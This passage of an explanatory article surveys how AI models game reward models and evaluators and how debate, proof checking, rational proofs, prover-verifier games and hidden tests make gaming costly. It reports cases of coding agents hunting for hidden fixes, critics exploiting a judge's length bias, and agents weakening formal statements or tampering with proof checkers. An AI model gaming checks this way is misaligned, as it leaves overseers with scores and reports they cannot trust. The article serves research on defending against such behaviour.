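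A second common fix is to use several judges or reward models, but this makes gaming harder only if they notice different things or have different evidence. Suppose each of three judges misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and an answer must satisfy them all. If their errors are independent, the fault gets past all three 0.8% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, it still gets past 20% of the time, and averaging their scores doesn't help. In the title of a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues state that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Huang and colleagues had a second panel of three different models review 56 exploits that the first panel had missed, and it missed 44 of them.

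Better tests address the problem more directly because they make the score depend on more of the work. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. For programs, this meant passing all the available tests (about 34 per problem on average) instead of only the two easiest. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. But a large program has many more combinations of features than anyone can test. On SpecBench, letting agents search longer for a program that passed the visible tests did not reliably close the gap, because the extra search selected only for what those tests covered.

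An evaluator can also remove the shortcut. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after deleting every trace of the later fixes and blocking internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the existing solution, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest problems. Some of the behaviour Gui counts, such as listing the installed software, may have been innocent.

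Gui attributes the habit to training in environments where the answer was available. The effort model leaves out learned habits, because its agents respond to the current reward for gaming. Removing the answer does make gaming counterproductive, since an agent that searches for a missing fix gains no points and has less time to write its own. But a model trained where searching was rewarded may keep searching anyway.

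## Can debate, proof checking and hidden tests make gaming costly?

An evaluator who can't judge an answer directly can require the agent to supply a proof that a program can check, defend its answer against an opponent, or pass tests it hasn't seen. An agent that cheats then risks a lower score, but how much it risks depends on the assumptions behind each scheme.

### Proof checking

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a checker can decide whether any candidate proof is valid, whatever produced it, although no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

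An agent therefore gains nothing from a confident tone, and searching longer is safe. A system that tries a million candidates against a sound checker ends up with a valid proof or with nothing, whereas a system that tries enough answers against an imperfect reward model may find one that the model overrates. A bogus proof and an honest admission of failure both score zero, though, so an agent loses by submitting a bogus proof only if it could have found a real one in the same time.

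An AI system can still exploit flaws in the formal statement or the proof checker. Suppose it has to find a fast algorithm for a hard problem and prove in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that the algorithm is fast. A reader can trust the checked proof without following it, but still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. If the statement's definition of running time let an algorithm do unlimited work in one step, the system could easily find a worthless algorithm that counts as fast.

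An agent that writes the statement it must prove has more freedom to game the proof checker. Suppose it must write a sorting program and prove it correct, but specifies only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds hidden probes and an integrity audit to the formal verifier, and describes a case in which the audit overruled the verifier.

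The checker may also contain a bug, or the agent may tamper with it or slip in a false axiom that lets it prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and an evaluator can repeat the check with separate software on a machine the agent can't reach. But no checker can settle an empirical question, such as whether a drug works, from axioms and definitions alone.

### Rational proofs

Some mathematical answers have no known proof short enough to check. Suppose a formula has *n* yes-or-no variables, and the evaluator wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible assignments satisfy it. Each assignment is quick to check, but as *n* grows there are soon too many to check them all.

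In 2012, Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed rational proofs, in which a scoring rule determines the prover's payment. The prover reports *N*, the number of assignments that satisfy a formula with *n* variables. The evaluator checks only one assignment, chosen at random, and treats *N*/2ⁿ as a forecast of whether it satisfies the formula. Under the Brier score, only the exact count earns the highest expected payment.

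The cost of a wrong count is the square of the error in the forecast, so a miscount of one costs

(1/2ⁿ)² = 4⁻ⁿ.

With 20 variables, this is about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The evaluator would have to scale the payments up to about $11 billion for a miscount of one assignment to cost one cent on average. With 50 variables, the cost is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Yet one assignment can decide the answer if the question is whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

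A lazy prover could check 10,000 random assignments and report the share that satisfy the formula. Its expected payment would be at most 0.000025 less than the payment for the exact count. The strict-cost condition holds, but the extra payment for counting exactly is far smaller than any plausible cost of doing so.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) defines the utility gap as the payment a prover loses by giving the wrong answer, and notes that a lazy prover may need some minimum gain before it makes the effort to answer correctly. The gap grows in proportion to the payments, so the paper compares protocols at a fixed budget. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) extends the Brier score to protocols with several provers, but any such protocol still needs a gap large enough to motivate correct answers.

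### Why debate might favour the truth

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes one call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge can settle the debate by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

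A liar has to defend every part of an argument, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. If a claim splits into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million basic claims. An opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in six choices.

However, the opponent may not know which step of an argument is false. Suppose a liar claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but no known practical method finds its factors. The liar divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, and faces the same problem at every later step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen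 and colleagues note that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
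4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

In each round, Alice earns points if she named the right direction of the inconsistency between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts, and loses points if she named the wrong one. Her reward is proportional to the size of the inconsistency. The last round compares Bob's probability with the human judgment. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob recovers what she lost earlier.

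In the example of the large number, suppose only one range contains a factor and Alice can't tell which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range in the same way, he is off by at most one point in the next round. Alice earns almost nothing, although Bob never finds a factor.

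The guarantee requires that an honest Alice can answer all her subclaims and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ*ε*. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug have positive results, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 have positive results, one faulty study can reverse the conclusion, and ρ = 50.

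Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in equilibrium. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, and the researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. The original preprint's main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

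The theorem also requires a lot of computation from Bob. Its bound on his effort includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. For nine subclaims, this factor is about 1.2 billion. Using fewer subclaims reduces his effort, but the protocol takes less work than checking everything only when ρ is well below *q*. The proof shows that a successful Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training would find him.

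*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her. She must then have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from her supporting papers exposes a lie with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Over three levels of such claims, the chance of catching her is at least 1/64 per debate, and 293 debates catch her with 99% probability. If each claim rested on 99 papers, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

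Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how people judge.

Both protocols assume that the human judge is right about the final claim and that everyone agrees on how subclaims combine. This is a problem when pieces of evidence share a weakness. For example, ten studies that suggest an AI system is safe provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption.

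The definition of stability allows for correlated errors, but its bound is then weak. With ρ = 4 and a 20% chance of error in each subclaim, the conclusion could be wrong 80% of the time. A debater can point out the shared assumption, but the judge must then decide how much it weakens the evidence, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

### What happens in actual debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy in choosing between two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting by groups of judges reached 65.3%. Conversations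 with a single AI that argued for one side did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance might explain the fall. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

People can also favour a debater for bad reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 written explanations from debates in which one debater appealed to a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but the sample was small.

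*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts and cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two pairings, where the critic didn't help. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

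A model that cheats will adapt to the judge, so it is more relevant to test debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. When a critic also tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct final answers.

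Slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. But slower training doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

The critic learned to game the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room for legitimate objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In a zero-sum debate, one side loses whatever the other gains by gaming, but this favours the truth only if it is easier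 to win with true arguments.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Prover-verifier games train the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used primary-school maths problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They used the sneaky solutions to train the next verifier, then repeated the cycle.

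A perfect verifier would be complete, accepting the helpful prover's correct solutions, and sound, rejecting every incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, an equilibrium exists exactly when both conditions can hold. They assume the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and they don't show that training finds the equilibrium.

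The verifier became harder to fool. A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

The training also helped people check solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that human reviewers, given 45 seconds per solution, made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on those from a less optimized model. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

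Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. They avoid it by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions so a verifier can check them. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate and the originals 57.0%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

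In these experiments, the trainers had an answer key, so the prover couldn't gain from a convincing wrong answer in its helpful role. Without an answer key, the protection depends on the verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that an AI verifier working near the limit of its ability may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the framework to other forms of interaction and tests it on checking code, where a program's behaviour can supply an answer key.

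### Hiding the tests

An evaluator can keep the agent from knowing what it will be tested on, rather than judge each answer more carefully. Hidden tests of a known specification, such as those in SpecBench, expose programs that work only on the visible tests. But a developer can neglect whole skills that a benchmark leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that no fixed, published set of tasks can always prevent this if it omits some tasks that matter to society.

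Suppose society cares equally about mathematics, programming and medicine, but the evaluator has tests only for mathematics and programming. A developer divides one unit of training effort among the three, and the model's score in each is the square root of that subject's share. If the developer knows which subjects are tested, it puts half its effort into mathematics and half into programming. The model then scores 0.71 in each and zero in medicine, an average of 0.47. If the tests are secret and the developer thinks all three subjects are equally likely to appear, it does best by dividing its effort equally, and the model scores 0.58 in each subject.

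The secret test would still give the specialized model 0.71 and the broader one 0.58, because it doesn't cover medicine either. Secrecy works only because the developer doesn't know that. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator draws one secret task at random, the loss to society is at most

4 × *B* × TV,

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about which tasks might appear and the tasks' importance to society. If scores range from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says something only when the distance is below 0.25.

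Using more tasks makes a score less noisy but reveals more about what the evaluator tests. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks, and the evaluator uses and then reveals *k* of them in each round. If the developer's beliefs match society's needs at the start, the loss after *t* rounds is at most 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + 400). After ten rounds, this bound is 0.36*B* with four tasks a round. With 32 tasks a round, it exceeds *B* and guarantees nothing. But if each task is a single right-or-wrong question, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.25 with four tasks, while with 32 it is at most 0.09.

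The evaluator can offset the leak by finding gaps in its tests and filling them, for example after users report failures. If it replaces a share *ρ* of its test distribution each round, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, Truong and colleagues' formula for the best number of tasks is

*k* = σ*ρN*/(√(*ρN*) − σ),

where *N* is the number of possible tasks. With *N* = 400, *ρ* = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives three or four tasks. The formula gives equal weight to the variance of the score and the bound on specialization, so an evaluator who needs a stable ranking of similar models would have to use more tasks and accept a larger leak.

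Truong and colleagues simulated this process with data from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. The evaluator initially knew how to test only four of eight skills. The developer's specialization increased steadily without corrections, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, but it peaked and then declined when corrections were included. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulation doesn't show what real developers believe about secret tests, and those beliefs determine whether the method works.

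### What a cheat must give up

| Scheme | What a cheat must give up | What the guarantee assumes | Where gaming stays cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | The whole reward for a valid proof | The statement means what it should, and the checker is sound | Weakening the statement or tampering with the checker |
| Rational proofs | Expected payment equal to the squared error of the forecast | The prover cares about any gain, however small | Small errors, such as a miscount of one |
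| Debate | The win, if the opponent exposes the lie | The judge is right about the final claim, and the argument is stable | Exploiting the judge's biases, or evidence with a shared flaw |
| Prover-verifier training | The reward for a correct and convincing solution | The trainers know the answers, and the verifier learns to resist deception | Flaws that the verifier misses once there is no answer key |
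| Hidden tests | Points on neglected skills, if they appear in the tests | The developer expects tests of everything that matters | Specializing in tasks that earlier rounds revealed |
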